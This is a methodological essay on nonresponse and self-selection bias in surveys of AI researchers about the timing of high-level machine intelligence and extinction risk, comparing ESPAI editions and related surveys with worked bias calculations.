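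The recontacted group had the highest response rate in the study, 24%, but the 352 people in it were already a selected group, about a fifth of the 1,634 authors invited in 2016. The 84 who answered again were 5% of the original list, and the 49 whose answers the team could match and use were 3%. The 3% figure is the relevant response rate for the finding that the group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

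The 2018 survey of conference attendees by Gruetzemacher and colleagues had an overall completion rate of 40% (164 of 406), twice the 2019 rate, but this counts only people who had already agreed to take part. The paper doesn't report how many refused. The rate among everyone approached would have been 20% if half had agreed, or 10% if a quarter had. Asking people face to face may still have been an excellent way to recruit, but we can't tell from the completion rate.

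### Comparing surveys of AI researchers

The table lists surveys that emailed invitations to authors or other researchers on a list. The response rates for 2016, 2019 and 2022 are based on the number of people contacted, while those for the 2023 ESPAI and for Dreksler and colleagues exclude emails that bounced.

| Survey | Year | Sampling frame | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
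| ESPAI | 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2,652 | 524 | 19.8% |
| ESPAI | 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | about 4,271 | 738 | 17.3% |
| ESPAI | 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15.0% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 2024 | Random sample of the 2023 ESPAI list | 9,407 | 582 | 6.2% |
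| UCL survey | 2025 or earlier | Researchers selected by the organisers | about 100,000 (estimate) | over 4,000 | 4% |
| Citation survey | 2026 | AAAI authors | 3,445 | 98 | 2.8% |

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe the UCL survey as probably the largest ever of AI researchers. AI Impacts gives the survey's response rate as 4%, and the estimate of 100,000 invitations comes from dividing its 4,000 answers by that rate. The citation survey comes from *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), which is not about forecasts but recruited from AAAI, one of the ESPAI venues. Its organisers wrote to every eligible AAAI author except those in regions their software did not support. After removing people who failed attention checks and one who had never reviewed a paper, they had 84 usable answers, or 2.4%.

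The rates fall steadily from 2016 to 2026, but the table is weak evidence of how fast researchers are becoming less willing to answer surveys. The surveys differ in length, topic and sampling frame, and probably in payment and the number of reminders. The three ESPAI editions are the most alike, and their response rate fell by only about six percentage points in seven years while the invitation list grew more than tenfold.

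The newest edition may have had a lower response rate. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 43% fewer respondents than in 2023. Fewer respondents could mean that AI Impacts invited fewer people, but it mentions tens of thousands who did not answer the 2024 edition. If the 1,580 people took that edition and 20,000 others did not, the response rate was about 7%.

Grace and colleagues call their 15% response rate typical for a large expert survey. They rely mainly on Michael Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, which had a median response rate of 26%. Larger mailings tended to have lower rates, and Hamilton expected about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, 15% is good. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2009 survey of life scientists that had a 15.7% response rate.

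Hamilton's benchmark is rough. He wrote it as guidance for industry more than 20 years ago, when people received fewer survey requests by email. His threshold of 20,000 also falls between the number of addresses ESPAI had (20,066) and the number that worked (18,459). A large mailing doesn't always produce a low response rate. The Polish survey went to more than three times as many people as ESPAI and required more than twice as much time, but 17% of them finished it. Scientists in one country may feel more obliged to answer a survey about their own profession than AI researchers around the world do to answer one about the future.

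Even a typical rate shows only that the organisers recruited about as well as others do, not that their results are as accurate.

### Why a question can have few answers

ESPAI assigns questions to respondents at random, so a single result is often based on far fewer answers than the survey had respondents. In 2023, 774 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question on when all occupations could be automated, and each of the 39 tasks received only about 250 forecasts.

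Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Each person received four of the 39 tasks, so the expected number of people per task was

2,778 × 4 ÷ 39 ≈ 285

Skipping, dropping out and data cleaning together could explain at most the difference between 285 and about 250. Even the question that people skipped most often, on when the job of AI researcher could be automated, got an answer from 90% of those who saw it. Item nonresponse is therefore best measured as a share of the people who saw the question, a number that AI Impacts publishes.

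The questions about human extinction have caused the most confusion. Respondents saw one of three versions. One asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, another specified that humans had failed to control it, and a third set a limit of 100 years. The versions received 1,321, 661 and 655 answers, for a total of 2,637 from 95% of everyone who took the survey. The last number alone could give the mistaken impression that fewer than a quarter of respondents were willing to answer.

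Showing a question to fewer people makes the result less precise. For a percentage near 50, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points with 2,778 answers, 3.8 with 655 and 8 with the 149 people who answered the first version in 2022. Random assignment doesn't add bias or remove existing bias. If worried researchers were more likely to take the survey, they are overrepresented to the same degree, on average, in every random subset of respondents.

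## Comparing the researchers who answered with those who did not

Organisers usually know who the non-respondents are, even though they don't know what they think about HLMI. A list of authors contains names and papers, and most researchers have a university web page, a LinkedIn profile or a page on Google Scholar, which counts how often other papers cite their work. The most common test for nonresponse bias in surveys of AI researchers is to take a random sample of non-respondents, look up their citations, career length, country, gender and employer, and compare them with the respondents.

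If respondents and nonrespondents differ on some trait, the organisers check whether people with that trait answer differently from people without it. They can check this only among respondents, since nobody else answered.

### Who was less likely to answer

For the 2016 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues looked up 406 respondents and 399 randomly chosen authors who had not responded. They used the region where each person was an undergraduate as a rough guide to origin, because many of the Asian respondents now study or work outside Asia.

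| Trait | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
| Undergraduate degree in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 0.28 |
| Undergraduate degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.02 |
| Average number of citations | 2,740 | 4,528 | 0.01 |
| Average years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 | below 0.001 |

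The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups did not differ. Grace and colleagues describe the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country as small. That is reasonable for country, but women were about half as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and the average non-respondent had 65% more citations. A few highly cited researchers can dominate an average, so the team also compared the logarithms of citation counts, which reduces their influence. On that measure, the typical respondent had about 365 citations and the typical non-respondent about 600, again a gap of roughly 65%.

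Missing information may have distorted the comparison. The team could not find the undergraduate region of 12.5% of non-respondents, compared with 8.4% of respondents, and it excluded people with missing data from the averages for citations and seniority. Someone with no Google Scholar page is more likely to be a student who has left research than a well-known professor. If such people were more common among non-respondents, the non-respondents were less senior than the table suggests.

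Traits are also correlated with one another, which makes simple comparisons hard to interpret. If academics have more citations than company staff, for example, respondents could have more citations partly because more of them are academics. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the report on the 2019 survey, uses a multiple regression, which estimates how each trait is related to responding while holding the others constant. Respondents had lower h-indexes than non-respondents and were more likely to work in academia. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) Men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents, a much smaller gap than in 2016. The team saw no evidence of a worrying level of bias.

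For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, relying on best guesses from public data. They reported how likely each group of researchers was to respond relative to the whole list, which had a response rate of 15%. Multiplying the relative figure by 15% gives the group's approximate response rate.

| Group | Likelihood of responding, relative to the base rate | Approximate response rate |
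|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% | 9% |
| Women | 66% | 10% |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% | 13% |

Grace and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2025 journal version that most groups responded at similar rates. This summary is generous, since three of the groups in the table responded at only about two-thirds of the base rate.

The figure for women is imprecise. If women made up 10% of the list, the two samples contained only about 24 women who answered and 62 who did not, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 100%. The 2016 survey makes a real gap more likely because, judging by its numbers, women responded at about 60% of the base rate.

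The results of the three surveys are most consistent on seniority and workplace. In all three, widely cited researchers were less likely to respond, and in both surveys that compared workplaces, so were researchers at companies. Busy people with high salaries probably have less reason to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire, whatever they think about HLMI.

### When a gap biases the result

A gap in who answers biases a result only if the trait is also related to the answer. For a trait that divides the list into two groups, the size of the bias is

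**bias = (group's share of respondents − its share of the list) × (group's average answer − everyone else's average answer)**

The formula assumes that, within each group, respondents and nonrespondents have the same opinions on average. If either bracketed term is zero, the trait causes no bias.

Suppose women make up 10% of the list and respond at 66% of the base rate, so that they make up 6.6% of respondents. Suppose also that 60% of men and 40% of women agree with some statement. Among everyone on the list, the share who agree is

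0.90 × 60 + 0.10 × 40 = 58.0%

and among respondents it is

0.934 × 60 + 0.066 × 40 = 58.7%

If men and women differed by 20 points on a question, the underrepresentation of women among respondents would shift the overall result by only about 0.7 points. Even if every man agreed and every woman disagreed, the error would be 3.4 points, because women are a small part of the list. In the 2023 survey, the women who responded generally expected less extreme outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), whether good or bad, so the survey may slightly exaggerate how extreme researchers' expectations are.

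Citations and seniority predicted who responded. In 2016, non-respondents had started their PhDs an average of 2.5 years earlier than respondents, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But neither trait predicted respondents' HLMI forecasts in a regression by Grace and colleagues, so leaving out some senior researchers should have had little effect on the forecast HLMI date.

However, a regression may find no relationship because it has too little data. The same regression found no significant difference between men's and women's forecasts, but only about 22 of the 406 respondents were women, and not all of them saw the question. The margin of error is so wide that women could have expected HLMI to take anywhere from about a third as long as men expected to two-thirds longer. The survey therefore did not show that women agreed with men. The gender gap was probably harmless in 2016 because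 few women were on the list.

Region is the one trait in these surveys that clearly predicted forecasts. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. With a response rate of 21.5%, Asian graduates made up about 33.5% of the whole list and 30.5% of respondents. Even if everyone else had agreed with the North Americans, the bias would have been

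(0.305 − 0.335) × (30 − 74) = +1.3 years

so the survey's date was at most about a year too late for this reason. A difference in opinion of 44 years had little effect because Asian graduates were only slightly less likely to respond.

The same calculation for 2023 uses a smaller difference in opinion and a larger gap in participation. Of the respondents whose HLMI forecasts the paper breaks down by region, 39% had been undergraduates in Asia. If they responded at 84% of the base rate, they made up about 46% of the list (0.39 ÷ 0.84). They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, which gives

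(0.39 − 0.46) × (−11) = +0.8 years

Weighting the responses to correct for the gap would therefore move the published date from 2047 to about 2046. The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for the year in which an average curve reaches 50%.

It is unclear which group the 84% describes. The paper applies it to people in Asia, but AI Impacts' FAQ applies it to people who did their undergraduate study there. The calculation above follows the FAQ. A graduate of a Chinese university who now works in California belongs only to the second group.

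Asian graduates also gave a higher median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 10% compared with 5% for graduates from Europe and North America. AI Impacts concludes that an unbiased survey would find AI to be "sooner and more risky", but critics of ESPAI usually suspect that worried researchers are overrepresented, which would make the results too alarming. The regional gap doesn't refute them, because a survey can have both too few Asian graduates and too many worried researchers.

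Company staff had the largest gap in participation, so a difference of opinion between them and academics would affect the results more than an equal difference between men and women. If 20% of respondents worked in industry, their share of the list would be about 33% (0.20 ÷ 0.61). Correcting for that gap would move the overall date by about 1.3 years for every ten years by which their forecasts differed from everyone else's.

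### Pressing people who did not reply

Public records contain researchers' traits but seldom their forecasts, so organisers who want non-respondents' forecasts have to ask them again. Müller and Bostrom tried this after their 2012–13 survey because they worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would not respond. They had anticipated this problem in their invitation, which asked people to answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

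Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote the 1972 critique of AI *What Computers Can't Do*, was not persuaded to take part. He had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference from which one of the four groups came. He replied that he wouldn't think of answering such a biased questionnaire, that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided", and that even writing the questions was a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom printed his reply, with his permission, as typical of the problem.

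This is a clear case of self-selection, since Dreyfus refused because of his opinion on the survey's subject. His answer might not have changed the published date, though. If he had ticked "never", Müller and Bostrom would have left his answer out of the medians, as they did for everyone else who chose that option, so their results could under-represent sceptics even when sceptics responded.

To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom randomly selected 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors. They sent them personal emails pressing them to respond and explaining that their answers would help reveal any bias. They could not do the same with the Greek association because they had written to its mailing list and didn't know which members had answered.

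Three people answered after being pressed, one from the conference group and two from the most-cited group. The table compares their dates for HLMI with those from earlier respondents in the same groups.

| New replies | Compared with | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference (1) | Group's mean | 12 years earlier | 9 years earlier | 2 years earlier |
| Philosophy conference (1) | Group's median | 8 years later | 55 years later | 169 years later |
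| Most-cited authors (2) | Group's mean | 19 years earlier | 47 years earlier | 138 years earlier |
| Most-cited authors (2) | Group's median | 9 years earlier | 25 years earlier | 40 years earlier |

The person from the conference gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI that was reported as nine years earlier than the group's mean and 55 years later than its median. A date could fall between the two because a few very late forecasts had pulled the mean up to 2092, while the median was 2048. But one of the numbers must be wrong, because nine years before 2092 is 2083 and 55 years after 2048 is 2103. Either way, this person expected HLMI decades later than the typical member of the group. The two most-cited authors expected it much earlier than their colleagues, with an average date of about 2025 for a 50% chance.

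Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but they warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. A short calculation shows how small. Suppose that four in five non-respondents really did expect HLMI later than their group's median. The chance that no more than one of three randomly chosen people would give a late date is

0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.10

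If non-respondents strongly tended to give late dates, three replies would still give dates at least this early about one time in ten, compared with half the time if there were no such tendency. The replies are therefore slight evidence against a strong tendency and almost no evidence about a moderate one.

Using the replies to correct the survey would be worse than ignoring them. The two most-cited authors would have to represent all 71 non-respondents in their group, and the group's mean date for a 50% chance would become

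0.29 × 2072 + 0.71 × 2025 ≈ 2039

Two people would have moved the result by 33 years.

Müller and Bostrom approached 28 randomly chosen non-respondents, but the three who eventually answered were also not a random sample, because the other 25 still refused or ignored the request. Anyone who felt as strongly as Dreyfus was probably among those 25. A useful follow-up needs a high response rate, which usually means spending much more effort or money on each person. Organisers could pursue 100 randomly chosen non-respondents with phone calls and larger payments. If 70 answered, the organisers would have a reasonable estimate of the non-respondents' average, which is the number missing from the formula for nonresponse bias.

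A less demanding approach is to ask people why they are declining. In the 2024 ESPAI, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain their reasons, but only 12 of the tens of thousands who did not take the survey used it. Two of the 12 said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI progress or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". AI Impacts points out that even "no time" is hard to interpret, because the same person might have found the time if they had been more concerned about AI.

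### Using late replies as a substitute

Organisers can look for nonresponse bias without contacting anybody again by comparing people who answered the first email with those who answered only after several reminders. People who answered late would not have answered if the organisers had stopped earlier, so they may resemble those who never did. Survey methodologists call this idea the continuum of resistance because it places everyone on a single scale from eager to unreachable.

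Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers. The first email brings 80 answers with a mean forecast of 25 years, and reminders bring 80 more with a mean of 29 years. The survey's overall mean is 27 years. If the 840 non-respondents resemble the late repliers, the mean for the whole list is

0.08 × 25 + 0.92 × 29 = 28.7 years

so the survey's result is about 1.7 years too early. If the trend continues beyond the last reminder, non-respondents would give even later dates and the error would be larger.

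No survey of AI researchers appears to have published a comparison of early and late replies. It would take little work, because online survey software normally records when each response arrives. Müller and Bostrom sent two reminders, ten days apart, and ESPAI sent at least four in 2023, so both surveys probably have enough late replies to compare.

The result would still need careful interpretation. In 2023 most people had only nine days to answer, so a "late" reply might come from someone who had been travelling for a few days. In a longer survey, opinions can change between the first email and the last reminder, especially if a company releases an impressive model in that time. The greatest weakness is the single scale, because people fail to answer for different reasons. A fourth reminder may get a reply from someone who forgot, but it is unlikely to have changed Dreyfus's mind. If non-respondents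 include both busy people and people who object to the survey, late repliers represent only the busy ones.

### Similar traits do not prove similar opinions

The three tests use different substitutes for the missing opinions: public traits, the answers of a few people who were persuaded to respond, and the answers of late repliers. Each test is useful only as far as its substitute reflects what the remaining non-respondents think.

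A comparison of traits can fail to detect nonresponse bias, as the hypothetical survey used earlier to explain that bias shows. In it, the half of researchers who expect HLMI in 20 years are three times as likely to respond as the half who expect it in 40. If both halves contain the same proportions of women, professors, company staff and Asian graduates, respondents will match non-respondents on all these traits, apart from chance differences. The survey's mean will still be five years earlier than the mean for all the researchers. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison could rule out a large bias from the traits they had measured but not from others.

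Because traits are only weakly linked to forecasts, a shortage of senior researchers, for example, does little to bias the results. But a trait that is unrelated to opinion is also useless for detecting whether people with certain opinions stayed away. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, traits such as region and gender explained at most a sixth of the variation in forecasts. Most disagreement was therefore between people with similar traits, and comparing traits can't show whether some of them were more likely to respond because of their opinions.

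Traits closer to the survey's subject are more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute checked its panel for ties to effective altruism and found an imbalance that comparing only citations, country and gender could easily have missed. Organisers of author surveys could similarly check whether non-respondents have written papers on AI safety or signed public statements about AI risk.

The 2019 survey allows a rare comparison of actual opinions, because its organisers already had the 2016 forecasts of the people they contacted again. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that in 2016, the 49 people whose answers the team could match had given a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062, slightly later than the full 2016 sample's date of 2058. Region may be part of the reason, since 14% of those who replied in 2019 had undergraduate degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not. But a four-year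 difference is small for a sample of 49 and may be due to chance. Everyone in the comparison had also answered at least one survey about HLMI, so it can't show what the roughly 1,300 authors who ignored the 2016 invitation believed.

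## Checking whether researchers with strong views answered more often

Critics of ESPAI most often suspect that researchers who expect powerful AI soon, or who worry about it, are more likely to answer, while those who find the subject foolish are less likely to. Comparing citations, countries and employers can't settle this, because the criticism is about opinions. Either tendency would push the results towards earlier dates for HLMI and higher probabilities of disaster.

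A survey's average can be right even if researchers with strong views answer more often. Suppose convinced believers and convinced sceptics were both three times as likely to answer as everyone else. The answers would be too spread out, but the average would still be right if the two camps were equally large and equally far from the middle. If one of these camps answered more readily than the other, the average would be biased towards its view.

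### What the critics object to

Scientific American published its article in early 2024, after headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told the magazine that he had read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected that respondents had to assume in some questions that HLMI will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He liked some of the questions, but thought the field needed a careful analysis of each risk rather than a survey of how much to worry.

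Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He called the extinction questions "baseless speculation" because they specified no mechanism, and he thought such results draw attention away from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that surveys like this one attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". She also pointed out that the survey's list of conferences left out two on AI ethics, which is a coverage error rather than nonresponse bias.

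The article also reports that AI Impacts has received funding from backers of effective altruism, and that some researchers think this influenced the questions. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider it a concern. Slanted questions would distort the answers of everyone who takes part, which is a different error from having an unrepresentative group of respondents.

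An earlier dispute was over a claim that public figures had drawn from one result of the 2022 edition, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the claim in 2023 and was not convinced. Sundin pointed out in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 4,271 people had been invited to the survey and 738 had responded, but only 162 had answered the question behind the claim.

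Those 162 people were asked about humans failing to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. Another 149 were asked a version that did not mention control, and their median was 5%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that the difference may have arisen only because different people got each question. The 2023 edition addressed the complaint about small numbers, since 661 people answered the question about control and the median was again 10%. It did not address self-selection, which a larger sample does not reduce.

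### Where people left the 2023 survey

AI Impacts published Katja Grace's long reply to the charge on 31 October 2025. Grace leads the survey and so has an interest in defending it, but readers can check many of her numbers against the published paper. Most of her evidence is about people who at least opened the survey. The table divides everyone with a working email address by how far they got in the survey.

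| How far people got in 2023 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the survey | 15,189 | 82.3% |
| Opened it but answered nothing | 492 | 2.7% |
| Answered something but did not finish | 128 | 0.7% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14.4% |

Van Erven answered the survey, and Margaret Mitchell probably never opened it. The top row, for people who never opened the survey, contains about 97% of all non-respondents, and the survey has no data from them.

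About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey. AI Impacts calculates the most that the other 5% could have changed the extinction results. Suppose those who left were the least worried 5%, and the least worried 5% of those who remained then skipped the second extinction question. The true medians would then be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the two sets of recorded answers, which are both still 5%. So sceptics quitting partway can't have produced the 5% median.

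Grace also argues that if many people had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, more participants should have quit when they reached them. This is weaker evidence, because people who disapprove of the questions may take part anyway, as Van Erven did. Someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey, with $50 on offer, has reasons to continue that someone looking at an unopened email does not have.

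The high answer rates are also weak evidence that respondents accepted the questions. Grace and colleagues write that respondents could skip every question except one. The required question was probably the one on the long-run effects of HLMI. It asks people to assume HLMI will exist, which Dietterich objected to, so a sceptic who reached it had to answer on that assumption or leave the survey.

For forecasts of dates, data cleaning removed more answers than skipped questions did. The team discarded up to 1,356 of 17,793 sets of answers, or 7.6%, mostly because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time. Those mistakes look more like confusion than opinion. The team kept answers of "never", which Müller and Bostrom's medians excluded, so the most sceptical forecasts still counted.

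The defence based on low drop-out works much less well for 2022, the edition that Melanie Mitchell and Sundin criticised. Only 536 of its 738 respondents finished, or 73%, and 559 answered the question on long-run effects. Of those, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If everyone who did not answer would have given less, the share would have been

0.48 × 559 ÷ 738 = 36%

A year later, when few people dropped out, the share fell to 38%, which would fit with unworried people having left the survey in 2022. But drop-out should have distorted the explicit extinction questions at least as much, because they came at the end of the survey, and their averages hardly changed. One rose from 15.7% to 16.2% and the other fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. A change of opinion or the wider list of venues may explain the fall on the first question better than drop-out does.

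Of the people who opened the survey, 492 (15%) answered nothing. AI Impacts says they could see only three pages before the survey required an answer, and that only the third mentioned human extinction, by which time many had probably left. This limits how many people can have left because the survey mentioned extinction. It is weaker evidence about whether people left because of their views on HLMI dates, since a researcher who finds such forecasts foolish might leave when first asked for one.

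Nobody knows what these people think, but we can calculate the worst case. Among respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If all 492 would have given less than 5%, the share would have been

0.578 × 2,704 ÷ (2,704 + 492) = 49%

and the median would have slipped just below 5%. If all 492 would have said that HLMI will never arrive, the average probability of HLMI by 2047 would have been 42.5% instead of 50%, which moves the date by about four years. So this route is not quite as small as AI Impacts suggests, at least in principle.

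People abandon surveys early for many reasons. In the ICLR 2025 survey, which asked machine-learning researchers about peer review and not about human extinction, 38% of those who began got no further than the first five questions. By comparison, losing 15% at the start looks ordinary, and it would be surprising if all 492 people who left did so because they objected to the survey.

Dietterich may not be one of them. The survey would have shown him only three pages unless he answered a question, so he may have read the questions in a published copy. If so, he never opened the survey, and his refusal doesn't appear in the data, just as Margaret Mitchell's full inbox doesn't.

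### How much respondents had already thought about the subject

ESPAI asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five options ran from "very little", for people who couldn't remember thinking about it, to "a great deal", for those with a particular interest. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal". AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety, since nearly all of them would choose that option.

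Grace concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. A handful of people even wrote to her to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But there are too few of them to be responsible for the median. Even if all 10.3% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, the share among the remaining respondents would be

(57.8 − 10.3) ÷ 89.7 = 53%

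so the median would still be 5% without them.

The 10.3% leaves out others who might have been keen to answer, since a researcher can have firm views about AI, and want to share them, without having made it a particular interest. The next option down, "a lot", was for people who had thought enough to have their own views. According to the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues, 1,113 respondents, at least 40% of the sample, chose one of the top two options.

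AI Impacts has a better argument, which leaves this larger group out of the analysis. In the preprint, 621 respondents had given the subject little or very little thought, meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Someone who has barely thought about a topic is unlikely to take a survey because of it or to have recognised the organisers. This is the strongest evidence in the reply, and it makes it hard to believe that strongly worried respondents produced the 5% figure.

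This check still compares respondents only with other respondents. Suppose 1,000 researchers on the list have hardly thought about AI risk, and 400 of them would put it at 5% or more if asked. An email about "the future of AI progress" might appeal slightly more to people who feel vaguely uneasy about AI than to people who think discussing its future is a waste of time. If 20% of the 400 answer and 10% of the other 600 do, the survey gets 80 answers of 5% or more and 60 lower ones. The median is then at least 5%, although most of the 1,000 would have given a lower number. Dropping respondents who had thought more about the risk would not reveal the problem, because nobody in this example has thought much about it or is strongly worried.

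People who had thought more gave a higher median for extinction, 9%. If they are overrepresented, averages on that question are probably somewhat too high, even though the overall median holds up. The preprint warns against reading much into the difference, because thinking about a risk may improve people's estimates, but people may also think about it because they are already worried.

One table in the preprint shows a far larger difference, and it is probably wrong. In it, 71% of those who had thought more about the subject gave over a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But another table gives a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The percentages also don't fit the overall result. About 1,020 respondents in total gave 10% or more, and the two groups would account for about 1,000 of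 them, leaving only about 20 among the roughly 970 people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought.

### Prior thought and HLMI dates

All of these comparisons are about risk. The preprint does not break down HLMI dates by prior thought, so it has no result for the 2047 date equivalent to the 5% result for risk. However, the survey did ask how much people had thought about when HLMI will arrive, and the team has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could quickly compare the dates.

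Without that comparison, it is still possible to limit the influence of the most engaged people. As reported earlier, 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the timing of HLMI. Suppose every one of them had been certain that it would arrive by 2047. The average probability among everybody else would then be

(50 − 7.6) ÷ 0.924 = 46%

and removing the enthusiasts would push the date back by about two years. Their real answers must have been less extreme than that, so their effect on the date was smaller. The calculation says nothing about respondents with a milder interest, who are more numerous and might also expect HLMI sooner than people who ignored the email.

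Time in the field and citations had no significant effect on the dates respondents predicted for HLMI, but neither is a good measure of how much a respondent had already thought about the question. A professor with thousands of citations may have thought about it far less than a first-year student.

### Sceptics who did answer

Other answers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey show that many unworried researchers took part. Of the 671 respondents asked how far concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, about 11% said almost entirely and 44% said to a large extent. Across the whole sample, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose a faster pace and 35% a slower one. In 2022, according to AI Impacts, a quarter of respondents put the chance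 of an extremely bad outcome at 0%.

These answers show that the sample includes enough sceptics to make it unlikely that the survey mainly attracted people alarmed about AI. Sceptics could still be underrepresented, however. If 55% of respondents attribute people's concerns to misunderstanding, the share among everyone on the sampling list could be 55% or 70%, and we can't tell which from the answers.

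### Reaching people who never opened the survey

Evidence about the 15,189 people who never opened the survey has to come from outside the questionnaire. Some of them may have recognised the organisers and guessed the subject despite the vague invitation, but AI Impacts doubts that this mattered much. In the 2024 edition, four people mentioned Grace's first name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts.

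Grace adds that people who studied in the United States should be more likely to recognize AI Impacts than those who studied in Europe or Asia, yet every group gave a median of at least 5% for extinction or similar outcomes. The highest median came from graduates of Asian universities, who were probably among the least likely to know a small research group in Berkeley. This is decent evidence against name recognition as the cause of the estimates. But it doesn't address whether people who had never heard of AI Impacts answered or ignored the survey because they found its topic, "the future of AI progress", exciting or silly.

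The refusal link in 2024 was the most direct attempt to hear from people who declined. It brought in 12 replies, two of them (17%) from people who wanted to prevent effects they expected the research to have. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. They weren't a random sample, because people with a complaint have more reason to click on such a link than people who are merely busy.

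Grace calls these replies a tiny informal poll and writes that they could mean something like 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. She thinks the real share is lower and that even 10% would have only a small effect. The arithmetic mostly supports her. In 2023, 10% of non-respondents would have been 8.5% of everyone with a working address. If all of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5% and everyone else resembled the respondents, the share giving 5% or more would be

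0.915 × 57.8 = 53%

and the median would remain at 5%. At 17%, the raw share among the 12 replies, the result would be just under 50%. If the same 8.5% all believed that HLMI will never arrive, its date would move back by about two years.

These sums include only people who refuse on principle, as Dietterich did in 2023 and Dreyfus had a decade earlier. Far more people probably delete the email within seconds without meaning to refuse, but their opinions may still affect whether they delete it. A researcher who finds the future of AI mildly interesting might keep the email for the evening, while a colleague who finds it mildly tiresome does not, and both would honestly say they were busy. A refusal link is poorly suited to detecting this kind of self-selection because people would have to name a reason they may not have noticed.

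### Engagement in the ICLR 2025 survey

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* surveyed the same research community about conferences that publish their reviews, and it shows how much participation can vary with involvement. In August 2025, the ICLR 2025 programme chairs sent the survey link to the conference's authors, reviewers, area chairs, senior area chairs and organisers. Area chairs compile the reviewers' reports and recommend which papers to accept, and senior area chairs are one level above them.

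Estimated response rates ranged from about 6% among authors to 89% among senior area chairs. Senior area chairs have more at stake in the subject, because they spend weeks each year on peer review and a change in the rules would change their work. They had also worked for the people who sent the link, so loyalty to the sender may have mattered as much as interest in the topic. Seniority alone can't explain the gap, because widely cited researchers were less likely than others to answer ESPAI.

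The 89% estimate may be too high. The survey was anonymous, so estimates by role rely on what respondents reported about themselves, and the question covered roles at any recent top machine-learning conference. Someone who had been a senior area chair at NeurIPS but only an author at ICLR could have raised the count. Even half of 89% would be about seven times the rate among authors.

The large gap in participation did not necessarily distort the results. Area chairs and senior area chairs were only about three percentage points more likely than respondents overall to support official AI-written reviews. Since they made up roughly 15% of the sample, leaving them out would change the overall figure by about half a point. Answers to other questions differed much more by position. About 70% of PhD students said that public reviews had helped them learn to write their own, compared with about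 40% of professors, so the overall figure for that question depends heavily on how many of each group replied.

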